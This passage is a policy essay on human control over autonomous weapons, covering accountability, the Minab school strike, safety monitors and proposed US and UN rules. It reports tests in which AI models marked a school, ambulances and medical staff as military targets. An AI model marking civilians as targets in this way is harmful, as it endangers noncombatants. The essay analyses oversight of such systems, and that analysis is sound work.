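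For a report published in October 2026, the Government Accountability Office surveyed officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including some that identify targets automatically. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* says that six officials had identified risks in using their systems in the field. But four said their project's requirements didn't match the department's principles for responsible AI, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment.

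Ten projects are too few to represent 300, and some were at an early stage. Identifying a risk is also a good sign, because it means somebody looked for one. The answers about monitoring are the most troubling, given how long Knight's fault ran while people watched the wrong screens. Defense Secretary Hegseth argued in January that moving too slowly is a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". That may be true of some projects, but an army can monitor a weapon after deployment without delaying it.

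Anthropic reached a more cautious conclusion about its own products. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) describes fully autonomous weapons as those that take people out of the loop entirely and automate both selecting and engaging targets. Amodei argues that frontier AI is too unreliable for these weapons and that, without proper oversight, they can't be trusted to show the judgement of trained troops. The objection is to today's technology, and Anthropic offered to work with the Pentagon to make it more reliable. It applies neither to the partly autonomous drones in Ukraine, which Amodei calls vital, nor to the Phalanx, whose software is much simpler. The statement gives no error rates and doesn't specify how reliable the technology would need to be.

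In tests published in November 2026 by Vals, an evaluation company, researchers showed general-purpose models satellite pictures of Minab in Iran, where a school stands beside a military compound. US missiles reportedly hit the school in February. NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing* reports that when asked to identify military targets, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school in 69 percent of its responses, while OpenAI's three models never did. In computer-generated battle scenes, Opus 5.5 also marked ambulances and medical staff.

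NDTV's *AI Models Regularly Misidentify Civilians As Military Targets In Tests* reports Anthropic's reply that the tests measure image recognition rather than competence in a real operation. That is fair, and software built for targeting might do better. But a weapon that chose its own targets from pictures would depend on image recognition. The gap between the companies also shows that models from different makers can make quite different mistakes, so one could help check another.

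*Testing the Limits* (Dorsey, 2026) objects that a ban on fully autonomous weapons sets a very low bar, since AI companies already help build tools that find and prioritise targets for human operators. A model that marks a school as a target is dangerous in these tools too. The person approving the target might catch the error, but only with information beyond the marked image, such as an up-to-date map.

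### What Petrov added

In 1983, Stanislav Petrov judged the Soviet satellites' warning of five missiles to be false. The same sunlight had caused all five reports in a single system, so they were not independent evidence of an attack. A program that counted warnings would have raised its estimate of an attack with each one.

Petrov doubted the missile warnings for reasons from outside the satellite system. He thought five missiles were too few for a real attack, he knew the system was new and didn't fully trust it, and ground radar showed nothing. He later said he had been far from sure, and that colleagues with purely military training might have reported an attack. Different people make different errors, so the outcome depended partly on who was on duty.

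Engineers could have written a rule requiring a second kind of sensor to agree with the first, and the Soviet Union later added a cross-check with another satellite, but a sceptical person is most useful before anyone has thought of such a rule.

### Loops with good records

Many machines have acted safely for decades without anyone approving each action. Vancouver's SkyTrain has run without drivers since the mid-1980s. Implanted defibrillators detect a deadly heart rhythm and deliver a shock without the approval of the patient, who may have passed out. They sometimes shock people who don't need it, but doctors accept this because a missed shock is often fatal. The F-16's ground-collision system has a similar justification.

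These machines can measure what matters, such as the distance to the next train or the rhythm of the heart, fairly directly. Their surroundings change little, and hardly anyone tries to deceive them. A train can respond safely to almost any doubt by stopping. Experience also accumulates quickly, since a line with 500 trips a day completes 30,000 in two months.

A Phalanx over open sea has some of these advantages. It measures speed and direction, and there is usually little else around. But it faces an enemy, so holding fire is not always safe. Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work over the open ocean, at high altitude and in well-organised airspace, but rejects them for close combat on the ground. A child crouching beside a road might be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb, and Ramos doubts that more data or computing power will solve this problem. The same scene can leave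 a soldier unsure too, but a soldier can wait, shout or move to see better. An autonomous weapon needs a similar option, and its designers have to decide how much uncertainty should make it hold fire.

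## Who is answerable when a closed loop does harm?

If a weapon fires when it should not have, the families of the dead will ask who is responsible. They may be asking who caused the deaths, who deserves blame, who must pay damages or stand trial, or who has to explain what happened.

After the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, the questions of who caused the harm, who was to blame, who would compensate the victims' families and who would explain what happened had different answers. The ship's crew killed 290 people, but how much blame they deserve is still open to argument because they believed they were under attack. Some of the families sued the US government and companies that had built the ship's Aegis combat system. A federal appeals court dismissed the suit in 1992 because American law bars claims over the armed forces' combat activities in wartime. In 1996 the United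 States agreed to pay the families $61.8 million in a settlement with Iran, without admitting legal liability. The Pentagon had published its explanation, a censored version of the US Navy's inquiry, within seven weeks of the shooting.

The claim that autonomous weapons leave nobody responsible is mainly about blame. Even if it is true, a state may still owe compensation and an explanation.

### The responsibility gap

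The philosopher Andreas Matthias named the problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004), which concerns learning machines in general. The argument runs roughly like this:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they control it, which means knowing how it will behave and being able to make it behave differently.
2. A machine that goes on learning while in use can come to follow rules that its makers never wrote and its operators cannot predict.
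3. For some of its actions, then, neither the makers nor the operators have enough control to be responsible.
4. The machine cannot be responsible in their place.
5. So nobody is responsible for those actions.

Matthias concluded that society must either do without such machines or face a gap that its usual ideas of responsibility cannot close.

Robert Sparrow applied the problem to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007) and added the moral premise that an army may fight only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths it causes. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs a column of enemy soldiers after they have clearly signalled surrender. The aircraft has not malfunctioned. Perhaps its software calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden.

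Sparrow then rules out each candidate. The programmers may have warned the army that the aircraft could attack the wrong people, in which case the army accepted the risk. If the aircraft makes its own choices, blaming the programmers for them is like blaming parents for what their adult children do. The commander sent the aircraft but did not choose the target, and the more freedom the aircraft has, the less fair it is to blame the commander for its choice. The aircraft cannot suffer, so it cannot be punished. Because none of them can fairly be held responsible, Sparrow concludes that using such a weapon is unethical.

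### Do the premises hold?

The case for excusing the programmers is weaker than it looks. Matthias had in mind machines that keep learning after they leave the factory, and few weapons in use are known to do that. The Phalanx gun, for example, follows fixed rules. Engineers who train a network and then freeze it can test the version that will be used. They can foresee kinds of mistakes, such as errors in unfamiliar places, even if they won't foresee every one. The regulator that investigated Knight Capital faulted the firm for lacking basic controls, and didn't need to find anyone who had predicted 4 million unwanted trades.

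Warning an army that buys an autonomous system doesn't make responsibility disappear. The warning gives the army a reason to hold back, and an army that ignores it is answerable for that choice.

A commander can answer for the decision to release a weapon even if nobody can predict its individual errors. Nobody controls an artillery shell in flight, and shells land in a scattered pattern, but people still blame an officer who fires them at a target beside a crowded market, because the officer knew about the scatter. Sparrow would reply that a shell only misses, whereas an autonomous aircraft chooses. But the commander knew that it would choose, and if nobody had measured how well, its unpredictability makes the decision to send it worse, because the commander was gambling with other people's lives.

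In *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016), Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller use the engineering idea of a tolerance to work out who is to blame when an autonomous weapon kills the wrong person. Somebody with authority decides how reliable the weapon must be. If it falls short, the people who designed, tested or fielded it may be to blame. If it meets a justified standard and still kills the wrong person, perhaps nobody is to blame, as when a well-built bridge collapses in a freak storm. This works only if someone has set a standard and shown that the weapon meets it, and the public evidence is nowhere near enough to show that for a weapon that chooses its own targets.

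Sparrow's premise about the machine is the least controversial. Engineers can repair or scrap it, but neither is a punishment.

Part of the responsibility gap remains. If a soldier deliberately shot prisoners, prosecutors could charge the soldier with murder. If a machine shot them, prosecutors might find that an officer took a reckless risk or a company skipped a test, but these are different and often lesser wrongs. Nobody would answer for the decision to kill people who had surrendered, because no person made it. I think this loss is real, but much smaller than it would be if nobody were responsible for anything.

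Whether the lack of a culprit makes the weapon unethical depends on Sparrow's moral premise. In its strict form, the premise would rule out much ordinary warfare, since a properly maintained bomb can fail and hit a house without anyone being at fault. A weaker version requires somebody to investigate, explain, compensate the victims and fix the problem, all of which states can do without finding a culprit.

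International law already makes states answer for their armed forces. According to Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026), a government that violates the laws of war must make full reparation, investigate war crimes by its own forces and prosecute where appropriate. These duties don't depend on whether an officer or a program picked the target. They are hard to enforce because the state that must investigate usually also holds the evidence. The families of the Vincennes victims waited nearly eight years for a settlement.

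### What command responsibility requires

Military commanders can also face criminal charges for crimes their forces commit. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court (ICC), prosecutors must show that the commander had effective control over the forces and knew, or in the circumstances should have known, that they were committing crimes or about to. Prosecutors must also show that the commander failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent, punish or report the crimes, and that the crimes resulted from a failure to control the forces properly.

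Holding commanders responsible for what their forces do is difficult even when the forces are human. In 2018 the International Criminal Court's appeals judges overturned the conviction of Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese militia leader, partly because the trial judges had not properly considered how little a distant commander could do about troops in another country.

Command responsibility hardly applies to a machine, because it requires a subordinate who has committed a crime, and a crime requires a guilty mind. An operator who deliberately enters the coordinates of a school commits a crime, and the commander may be responsible for failing to stop that person. But if the software mistakes the school for a barracks, no subordinate may have committed a crime. Prosecutors would then have to charge the commander directly for deciding to use the weapon.

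A direct charge usually requires intent and knowledge. Under Article 30 of the same treaty, that means the accused either meant to cause the result or was aware that it would happen in the ordinary course of events. Suppose a weapon attacks the wrong target once in 1,000 uses. A commander who launches it once can truthfully say that a wrongful attack seemed very unlikely. For a commander who authorises 5,000 launches, the chance of at least one wrongful attack is

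1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3 percent

That commander knows that a wrongful attack will almost certainly happen, but doesn't know which launch it will be or who will die. I doubt a court would treat this as knowledge about a particular attack, since any army that fires thousands of shells knows something similar.

A commander's knowledge of the risk is easier to prove after the first accident. A commander who has read three reports of the weapon attacking ambulances can hardly call the fourth attack unexpected. Reports of mistakes are therefore useful legally as well as technically, but their legal use also gives a cautious officer a reason not to ask for them.

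Some courts accept less than full knowledge. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia treated recklessness, meaning knowingly taking a serious risk, as enough for some attacks on civilians. ICC judges have generally read Article 30 more strictly. Human Rights Watch uses the broader standard, which counts a serious violation as a war crime if it is committed deliberately or recklessly. A commander who sends out an untested weapon might be guilty under the broader standard but not the stricter one.

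In an essay on The Cove, an Australian Army website for professional discussion, a commander receives a recommendation at 2:47 a.m. from an ally's AI model, with a confidence of 0.94. The commander has 90 seconds, and the legal officer has 30 seconds to advise. Under Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, the commander has duties to prevent breaches of the laws of war. But according to the essay, published Australian doctrine does not yet specify what a commander must check before accepting an AI recommendation. That gap would also make it hard to show afterwards that the commander had checked too little.

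### The moral crumple zone

The responsibility gap is the worry that nobody will be blamed when a closed loop does harm. Putting a person in the loop can create the opposite problem, where the wrong person takes all the blame.

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that the nearest human operator can take the blame for an accident even if they had very little control over what the system did. She calls this a "moral crumple zone" because it protects the reputation of the technology and its makers, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

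One of Elish's cases is a March 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road. The car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash, but the software kept changing its classification of her and failed to predict her path. Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever the car was driving itself, and had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was looking at a phone.

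Federal investigators blamed Vasquez's inattention but also criticised Uber for poor safety procedures and for doing too little about drivers' tendency to stop paying attention. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

Vasquez did something wrong, but Uber had given one person a job that people are known to do badly and had removed two protections against failure. The criminal case dealt only with Vasquez.

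The essay on machine speed in The Cipher Brief argues that when human approval is only nominal, responsibility lies more with the developers, the testers, the commanders who set the weapon's limits and the policymakers who approved it.

This seems right, because those people had time to think and could have changed the system, but the officer may still share the blame. The Cove's essay ends by reminding commanders that they can say no. An officer who approved a strike they couldn't check, when they could have refused without serious consequences, is partly to blame, though one whose predecessor lost the post for refusing too often has a much better excuse. Finding a developer at fault also needn't clear the operator, because blame isn't a fixed amount to be divided between them.

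Moving responsibility upstream risks what political theorists call the problem of many hands. If 200 people each made a small contribution to a weapon, each can blame the other 199. Removing the approval gate would mean the approver could no longer be a convenient scapegoat, but it wouldn't make investigators look any harder at those 200 people.

AI agents may make the approver's position worse. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (Davidovic, 2026) considers language-model agents that combine reports from many sensors. A commander might tell such an agent that one of several trucks holds a hostage and ask which one. The agent would decide which cameras to point, which reports to rely on and when it had enough evidence. Davidovic argues that human judgement becomes ineffectual in those parts of the process, and that some of these agents can't be justified for lethal operations in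 the foreseeable future. An officer could still refuse the final recommendation, but would be judging it on evidence that the agent had selected and combined. Davidovic says it is unclear how far armies have got with such systems.

### One mistake under three designs

Suppose a drone's software mistakes a lorry carrying a drilling rig for a mobile rocket launcher, because its training pictures included hardly any drilling rigs. The drone fires and kills three workers.

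With an approval gate, an officer looks at a still picture and a label for 20 seconds, then approves. With a veto window, a supervisor sees the same picture for 10 seconds and does nothing. With no gate, a commander has authorised the drone to attack rocket launchers in a certain valley for one hour.

| Design | Who is nearest to the decision | That person's best excuse | Records that would test the excuse |
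|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | The officer who said yes | The picture was too poor to check, or refusing was not a real option | The exact screen, how long it was visible, what else the officer could open, and what happened after earlier refusals |
| Veto | The supervisor who did nothing | The alert never arrived, too many came at once, or the veto got lost | Times of sending and display, the number of other alerts, the state of the radio link, and who was on duty |
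| No gate | The commander who set the area, the hour and the target type | Nobody had passed on the fault, and the valley was thought to be empty | The order, the intelligence about civilians, the test results, and reports of earlier mistakes |

In all three cases, the developers and testers may be at fault if they knew that drilling rigs were common where the army planned to fight, or if they never asked. To find out, investigators need the software version, the sensor data, a description of the training images and any warnings that came with the product.

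A veto window, in which the system acts unless a supervisor objects, makes blame hardest to assign because silence, unlike approval, may not have been a decision. An approval gate leaves the clearest record, but if the log contains only a name and a time, it also makes the operator an easy scapegoat. Without a gate, the commander can't shift blame to an operator, but the commander's decision was also more general. A prosecutor would find it harder to connect an order covering a whole valley to the deaths of three particular people.

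The Cove's essay proposes some simple improvements. Before a strike, the operator would read out the recommendation, its confidence score, the model's identity and where its data came from, and the commander would acknowledge each one. The unit would keep these details for later review. The essay also suggests questions for the legal officer, including what the commander would ask with ten more seconds. The answer would be useful evidence of what the commander didn't know at the time. I would also save what the screen displayed, and have someone outside the unit keep the records.

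### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli campaign against Iran, two US Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation carried by the Los Angeles Times. Much of the investigation relies on unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry. Iranian state media reported 168 dead, and Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* notes that there has been no final count.

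The best-supported finding is that the target data was wrong. The school building had once been part of a naval compound of the Revolutionary Guard, and US records still listed it as a military site. Satellite pictures show that walls separated it from the compound by 2017. A picture from 2018 shows bright murals, a football pitch and play markings. Human Rights Watch, citing The New York Times, says that officers at US Central Command created the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data. One intelligence analyst had noticed changes at the site as early as 2019, but logged them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. Prospect's *The US guided missile attack on a school in Minab* (2026) reports that the attack had 13 targets, 12 inside the compound and the school.

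People reviewed the target, a process that usually involves intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders. But officials told Bloomberg that Maven, the Pentagon's targeting software, had reduced much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to several minutes. Defense Secretary Hegseth had also cut some of the Pentagon's civilian-protection teams by roughly 90 percent, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. Nobody from these teams looked at the school, although such checks had become routine. The officials didn't know whether a check would have caught the mistake.

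AI's role is less clear. The site was entered into Maven with its old military label and was among the targets the software recommended for the first day. Officials said that some staff relied too much on the software and expected it to flag stale information, for reasons that remain unclear. Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, the company added a function that checks for inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target. This suggests that such a check was technically possible earlier, but it doesn't show that Palantir had promised one.

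The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* points out that nothing published establishes that AI chose the school by itself. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, has said that humans make the final decision on what to attack. The public still doesn't know who approved this target, what was on that person's screen, whether anyone looked at a recent picture, or how Maven ranked the site against others.

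Minab therefore counts against the idea that human approval is enough, but it doesn't support removing that approval. A fully automatic system using the same database could have sent the same missiles to the same building. The school had stood there for years, and somebody could have looked at a current satellite picture before the strike. The hurry came from a plan to hit more than 1,000 targets in a day. Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

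On 17 September, a UN fact-finding mission said it had reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. According to The Times of Israel's *UN mission*, it found that the failure to update the data and verify the target "went beyond mere negligence", and that US forces had acted recklessly, knowing there was a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building. The mission took the repeated hits as evidence that the school was the intended point of impact, according to Truthout's *UN Inquiry Finds US Strike on Minab, Iran, That Killed 123 Children*. The repeated hits rule out a stray missile, but they are equally consistent with officers aiming at the building because they wrongly thought it was military.

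The mission is not a court, and the White House and the State Department rejected its report. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, also thinks the mission could have said more to make its case convincing. Convicting an individual would be harder, because a prosecutor would have to name someone who knew of the risk and went ahead. As far as anyone outside the inquiry can tell, the analyst who noticed the changes didn't choose the target, and the people who chose it may never have seen the analyst's note.

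The Pentagon has not given a public account. Reuters reported in March that it had raised its inquiry to a formal investigation that can lead to discipline, according to Prospect. In July, members of Congress demanded the findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). CNN reported that the Pentagon had delayed a related intelligence review, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. In September, officials told Bloomberg that the main report had been nearly finished for several months, but the Pentagon still described the matter as under investigation. After the Vincennes shot down the airliner, a version of the inquiry was public in under seven weeks.

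On 22 November, the state broadcaster Press TV quoted an Iranian vice-president, Majid Ansari, as saying that Iran had sent filings to courts in the United States and four European countries, and was considering going to the International Criminal Court (ICC). The United States is not a member of the ICC. Any claim against the US government in an American court would probably face the same wartime exception that ended the Vincennes families' suit.

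## Can people stay in charge without approving every action?

People reviewed the target list that included the school in Minab, and missiles still hit the school. Approval at the end of a process may be worth little if nobody had the right information earlier. Engineers, lawyers and officers have proposed arrangements in which people make fewer decisions or make them earlier.

### Limits set before launch

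Before a weapon is launched, a commander can decide what kind of target it may attack, where, for how long and how many times. In a joint project on human control, SIPRI (2020) and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) also considered changing the weapon's surroundings, such as by keeping civilians out of an area. This can make a weapon safer without changing its software.

Suppose a civilian lorry that looks like a rocket launcher drives into a certain valley once every ten hours on average. If these visits are independent, the chance of at least one during a mission of T hours is

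1 − e^(−T/10)

That is about 10 percent for a one-hour mission and 91 percent for a 24-hour one. The software is equally bad at recognising lorries on both missions, but it has fewer chances to get one wrong on the short one. The calculation depends on the commander knowing how often lorries pass through the valley. If a quarry has just reopened and a lorry now comes every hour, the risk for the one-hour mission is 63 percent.

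A cap on the number of attacks limits the damage from a fault. A drone that is allowed two attacks can make at most two mistakes before a person looks at the results. A hundred drones with the same fault could make 200, so the cap should cover the whole fleet. That is hard to arrange if jamming keeps the drones from communicating.

When people have no time to override a machine, they exercise control by deciding whether to let it operate at all, according to guidance from the University of York. Before they allow it to operate, they need enough evidence that it will behave safely and legally. Limits on area and time make this evidence easier to collect, because testers need to cover only the conditions within those limits.

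### Vetoes, automatic modes and irreversible acts

A veto window has to be long enough for the supervisor to judge all the alerts that arrive together. If five arrive at once, each takes 10 seconds to judge and the window lasts 30 seconds, the supervisor gets through three, and the machine carries out the other two actions unexamined. A designer could make the machine wait until the supervisor has opened the alert. That solves the problem, but the machine is waiting for a person again, which is close to an approval gate.

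When a weapon has an automatic mode for use only under attack, the crew has to judge when an attack has begun and switch the mode off when it ends. Accidents can happen even if the crew gets the timing right. In February 1991, during the Gulf War, the battleship USS Missouri responded to an Iraqi missile attack by releasing chaff, a cloud of metallic strips that confuses radar. The Phalanx gun on a nearby escort, USS Jarrett, was in automatic mode. It aimed at the chaff and fired, and four rounds hit the Missouri.

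Some designers would require approval only for actions that cannot be undone. This suits cyber defence, where many actions are easy to reverse. It changes much less for weapons, since almost every shot is irreversible and would still need approval. It also misses harm that builds up from small steps. A rule requiring approval for any large trade would have let through nearly all of Knight Capital's unwanted trades, because few would have looked alarming alone, so the rule would need to apply to the running total.

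### Safety monitors

A complicated controller can run a machine most of the time if a simpler one is ready to take over. The computer scientist Lui Sha described this arrangement, called Simplex, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). Engineers test the simple controller thoroughly and work out the conditions from which it can recover. A monitoring program switches to the simple controller before the machine leaves those conditions. Sha's example was the Boeing 777, which had a sophisticated new flight controller and a secondary one based on the older 747's.

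A monitor can keep a drone inside a boundary. The simple controller only has to brake, and the monitor must hand over while there is still room to stop:

distance needed = speed × delay + speed² ÷ (2 × braking)

At 25 metres per second, with a delay of 0.2 seconds and braking of 5 metres per second squared, the drone needs 67.5 metres to stop. At twice the speed it needs 260 metres, so a faster drone can use less of the area it has been given.

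Here, people make their decisions at the design stage, when they choose the boundary and the fallback. The F-16's ground-collision system is a monitor of this kind, and its fallback is to roll upright and pull up. A monitor can fail if it relies on the same faulty sensor as the main controller. If someone broadcasts a false navigation signal, both programs will calculate that the drone is inside its boundary when it is not.

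The larger difficulty with weapons is finding something simple to check. A program can use simple arithmetic to test whether a drone has crossed a boundary. Nobody has a simple, well-tested program that recognises a soldier who is trying to surrender, and software that could would probably be as complicated as the controller it was checking. Holding fire is also a poor fallback when a missile is approaching.

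### A ship with explicit limits

Suppose a frigate is escorting a tanker through a strait that airliners and helicopters also use. The frigate carries short-range interceptors. Its captain has approved a rule, tested with the weapons disconnected, under which the computer may fire without asking only if an object is

- within 5 kilometres of the ship
- below 100 metres
- faster than 200 metres per second
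- on course to pass within 200 metres of the ship
- outside the arc where the tanker is sailing.

The captain switches the rule on when an attack begins. It expires after ten minutes or six interceptor launches unless the captain renews it, and a sailor can disconnect the weapons at any time. A separate monitor checks the same limits before each shot and blocks the firing circuit if any is broken.

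The table uses invented but plausible figures for six objects heading for the ship outside the tanker's arc.

| Object | Speed (metres per second) | Height (metres) | Time to cover 5 km | What the computer does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-flying missile | 300 | 5 | 17 seconds | Fires |
| Attack drone | 50 | 50 | 100 seconds | Leaves it to the crew |
| Helicopter | 70 | 50 | 71 seconds | Leaves it to the crew |
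| Airliner after take-off | 130 | 2,000 | 38 seconds | Leaves it to the crew |
| Friendly jet flying low | 250 | 60 | 20 seconds | Fires |
| Missile diving from high up | 900 | 3,000 | 6 seconds | Leaves it to the crew |

The speed limit is useful because a crew has time to examine slow objects, which include most of the civilian aircraft. The drone and the helicopter look similar by these measures, so a person has to tell them apart.

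The last two rows are mistakes. To prevent the one with the jet, the captain could order friendly aircraft to stay well away, but that fails if a damaged one comes back by the shortest route. For the diving missile, the crew could add a second rule covering steep dives above 600 metres per second, which no airliner could fly. The tanker's arc also has a drawback, because a missile that comes from behind the tanker will not trigger an automatic shot.

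If the captain is wounded and nobody renews the rule, the ship goes back to manual control in the middle of an attack. A rule that never expired would avoid this, but a crew could leave it on for the rest of the voyage. An alarm at nine minutes would help prevent the rule from lapsing by accident, and it needs only one sailor with written authority to answer it.

### Three standards for human control

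Lawyers and officials have tried to write standards that cover all such designs. The best known is "meaningful human control", a term its supporters use for quite different requirements. In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for it. The machine's behaviour should respond to the relevant reasons of the people in charge, and its actions should be traceable to at least one person who understood the machine and their own responsibility for it. A weapon might meet both conditions without a person approving each action.

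Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini propose a stricter, graded form of human control in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (2021). They want a person to catch the machine's errors, be answerable for the result, and ensure that a moral agent makes decisions about people's lives. How much control this requires depends on the weapon and its use. On their scale, a person may choose the target, choose from the software's suggestions, approve the software's selection, have a limited time to veto it, or have no part in the decision. The strictest levels apply by default, and states would have to agree on any exceptions. A veto might be enough for a system that only defends against incoming missiles.

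The American standard, Directive 3000.09's "appropriate levels of human judgment", has no default level.

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) propose a third standard. They argue that meaningful human control assumes a machine with little autonomy and a person who micromanages it. Their model is mission command, an approach with Prussian origins that many Western armies now say they follow. A commander states the purpose of an operation, the desired outcome and the acceptable risk, and subordinates decide how to achieve that outcome. The commander also assigns roles, sets constraints and monitors progress.

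None of the three comes with a list of permitted weapons, but applied to particular cases they would probably give different answers.

| Use of force | Graded meaningful human control | Appropriate human judgment | Meaningful human command |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ship fires automatically at missiles while a sailor can stop it | Allowed, if states agree on the exception | Allowed | Allowed |
| A drone attacks tanks in an empty desert for an hour while its commander watches | Forbidden without an exception | Allowed after senior review | Allowed |
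| A drone hunts radars with no contact after launch | Forbidden without an exception | Allowed after senior review | Doubtful, as nobody can monitor it |
| Drones chase an enemy column out of their assigned area to achieve the commander's purpose | Forbidden | Forbidden unless an operator agrees | Possibly allowed |
| Officers examine and approve each target, but nobody has settled the purpose or the acceptable risk to civilians | Possibly allowed | Doubtful | Forbidden |

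The problem with the graded standard is that its default requires a working radio link. Over an empty desert, a one-hour limit might protect civilians about as well as a pilot with a poor picture, but under that default the army could not use the weapon once jamming began. Amoroso and Tamburrini allow exceptions, but governments would have to negotiate them.

A rule requiring "appropriate" judgment avoids that problem by leaving the level open, but an army can then call almost any level appropriate, which makes it very hard to show that anyone has broken the rule.

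Mission command relies on qualities that machines may lack. A lieutenant ordered to hold a bridge knows, without being told, not to shoot the wounded, and can face a court martial for doing so. Hepworth and colleagues recognize part of this difficulty and mark several principles of mission command as only partly applicable to machines. The Australian doctrine they use bases mutual trust on competence at the assigned task. An army could test a drone's competence, but the lieutenant's trustworthiness also comes from sharing the army's sense of what the task excludes.

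### The American bills

In July 2026, four members of the House of Representatives introduced the *Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act of 2026* (H.R. 9729), which was referred to the House Armed Services Committee. The bill would require the Pentagon to identify each person responsible for authorising, supervising and ending a use of force that involves an autonomous weapon or an AI-enabled system. Any decision to use such a system to kill would need "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop".

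Because of the "or", oversight alone would be enough, so a supervisor with a veto would do. Also, the decision in question is whether to use the system, and a commander could make that decision once, an hour before the first shot.

A separate clause is stricter. For the first five years, a commander or operator would have to verify "any target" using "a secondary source or data that is not exclusively generated by artificial intelligence". The bill does not define "target". If it means a particular truck, somebody would have to check each truck, and a drone that finds its own trucks in a valley could not attack them without something like an approval gate. If it can mean a type of target, the commander could do the check before launch, and the clause would add little.

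The second source might also be wrong. The outdated records behind the Minab strike came from people, so they could have passed this test. Requiring recent evidence would have been more useful there than requiring evidence from outside the software.

The bill exempts American missile defences and other systems designed to stop weapons used against the United States or its forces. Waiving the approval requirement for these systems is sensible, because a crew may have only seconds to act. But the exemption covers everything in the section, including the duty to identify who was responsible. The short reaction time doesn't justify waiving that duty, because a navy can record an officer's name beforehand.

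The Pentagon would have a year to report how far the new procedures had prevented or delayed the use of force. The dispute has few such figures, so these would be valuable. They would be more valuable if the Pentagon also had to separate the strikes a check had stopped into those that would have been wrong and those that would have been right.

If Congress does not pass H.R. 9729 before the current term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to introduce it again. A rival Senate bill, the HALO Act, would give a human commander the final say on any action by an autonomous weapon, according to Gizmodo's *Democrats Want a Military AI Restriction Law Following Anthropic’s Pentagon Fallout*. Of these proposals, the HALO Act comes closest to requiring human approval before a weapon acts.

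The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the 2027 defence bill on 10 June. According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and adds specific requirements. Operators must be able to supervise a system, intervene and end its operation. The system must have a fail-safe that allows manual control, and must record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The Pentagon would also collect reports of failures and near misses, and could not use AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon.

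This could be stricter than H.R. 9729 for a drone in a jammed area. Nobody can take manual control of a drone that has lost its link, so the drone may have to end its operation when the link fails. A timer set before launch does not give anybody manual control, though officials might argue that it is a way of ending the operation.

The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies. Its framework would have a Pentagon testing office check that weapons work against an enemy who adapts, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funds by two-thirds. A committee's draft has no legal force until both chambers pass the same text and the president signs it.

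### The Red Cross and the UN talks

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) puts more weight on the choice of target than on human approval of each strike. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes a ban on autonomous weapons that people trigger by their presence, or whose target profile represents people. Other autonomous weapons could attack only military objectives "by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. That would rule out a bus carrying soldiers, which is a military objective only while it carries them and may be full of civilians by the time a weapon strikes.

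These rules would allow the frigate's defences and a drone that hunts radars. They would forbid a drone that searches for infantry, even within tight limits on area and time. The ICRC argues that software would often have to recognise who is wounded or surrendering, and it finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which this would not carry a significant risk of unlawful attacks. The rules' weakness is that a weapon restricted to permitted targets can still mistake a drilling rig for a rocket launcher. It is also easier to recognise a tank than to recognise that its crew has given up.

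Governments discuss these weapons under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which has 128 member states. After three years of work, a group of experts from those states agreed on a text on 5 September 2026. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reports that the text is not binding and that the United States had sought flexibility on human judgment.

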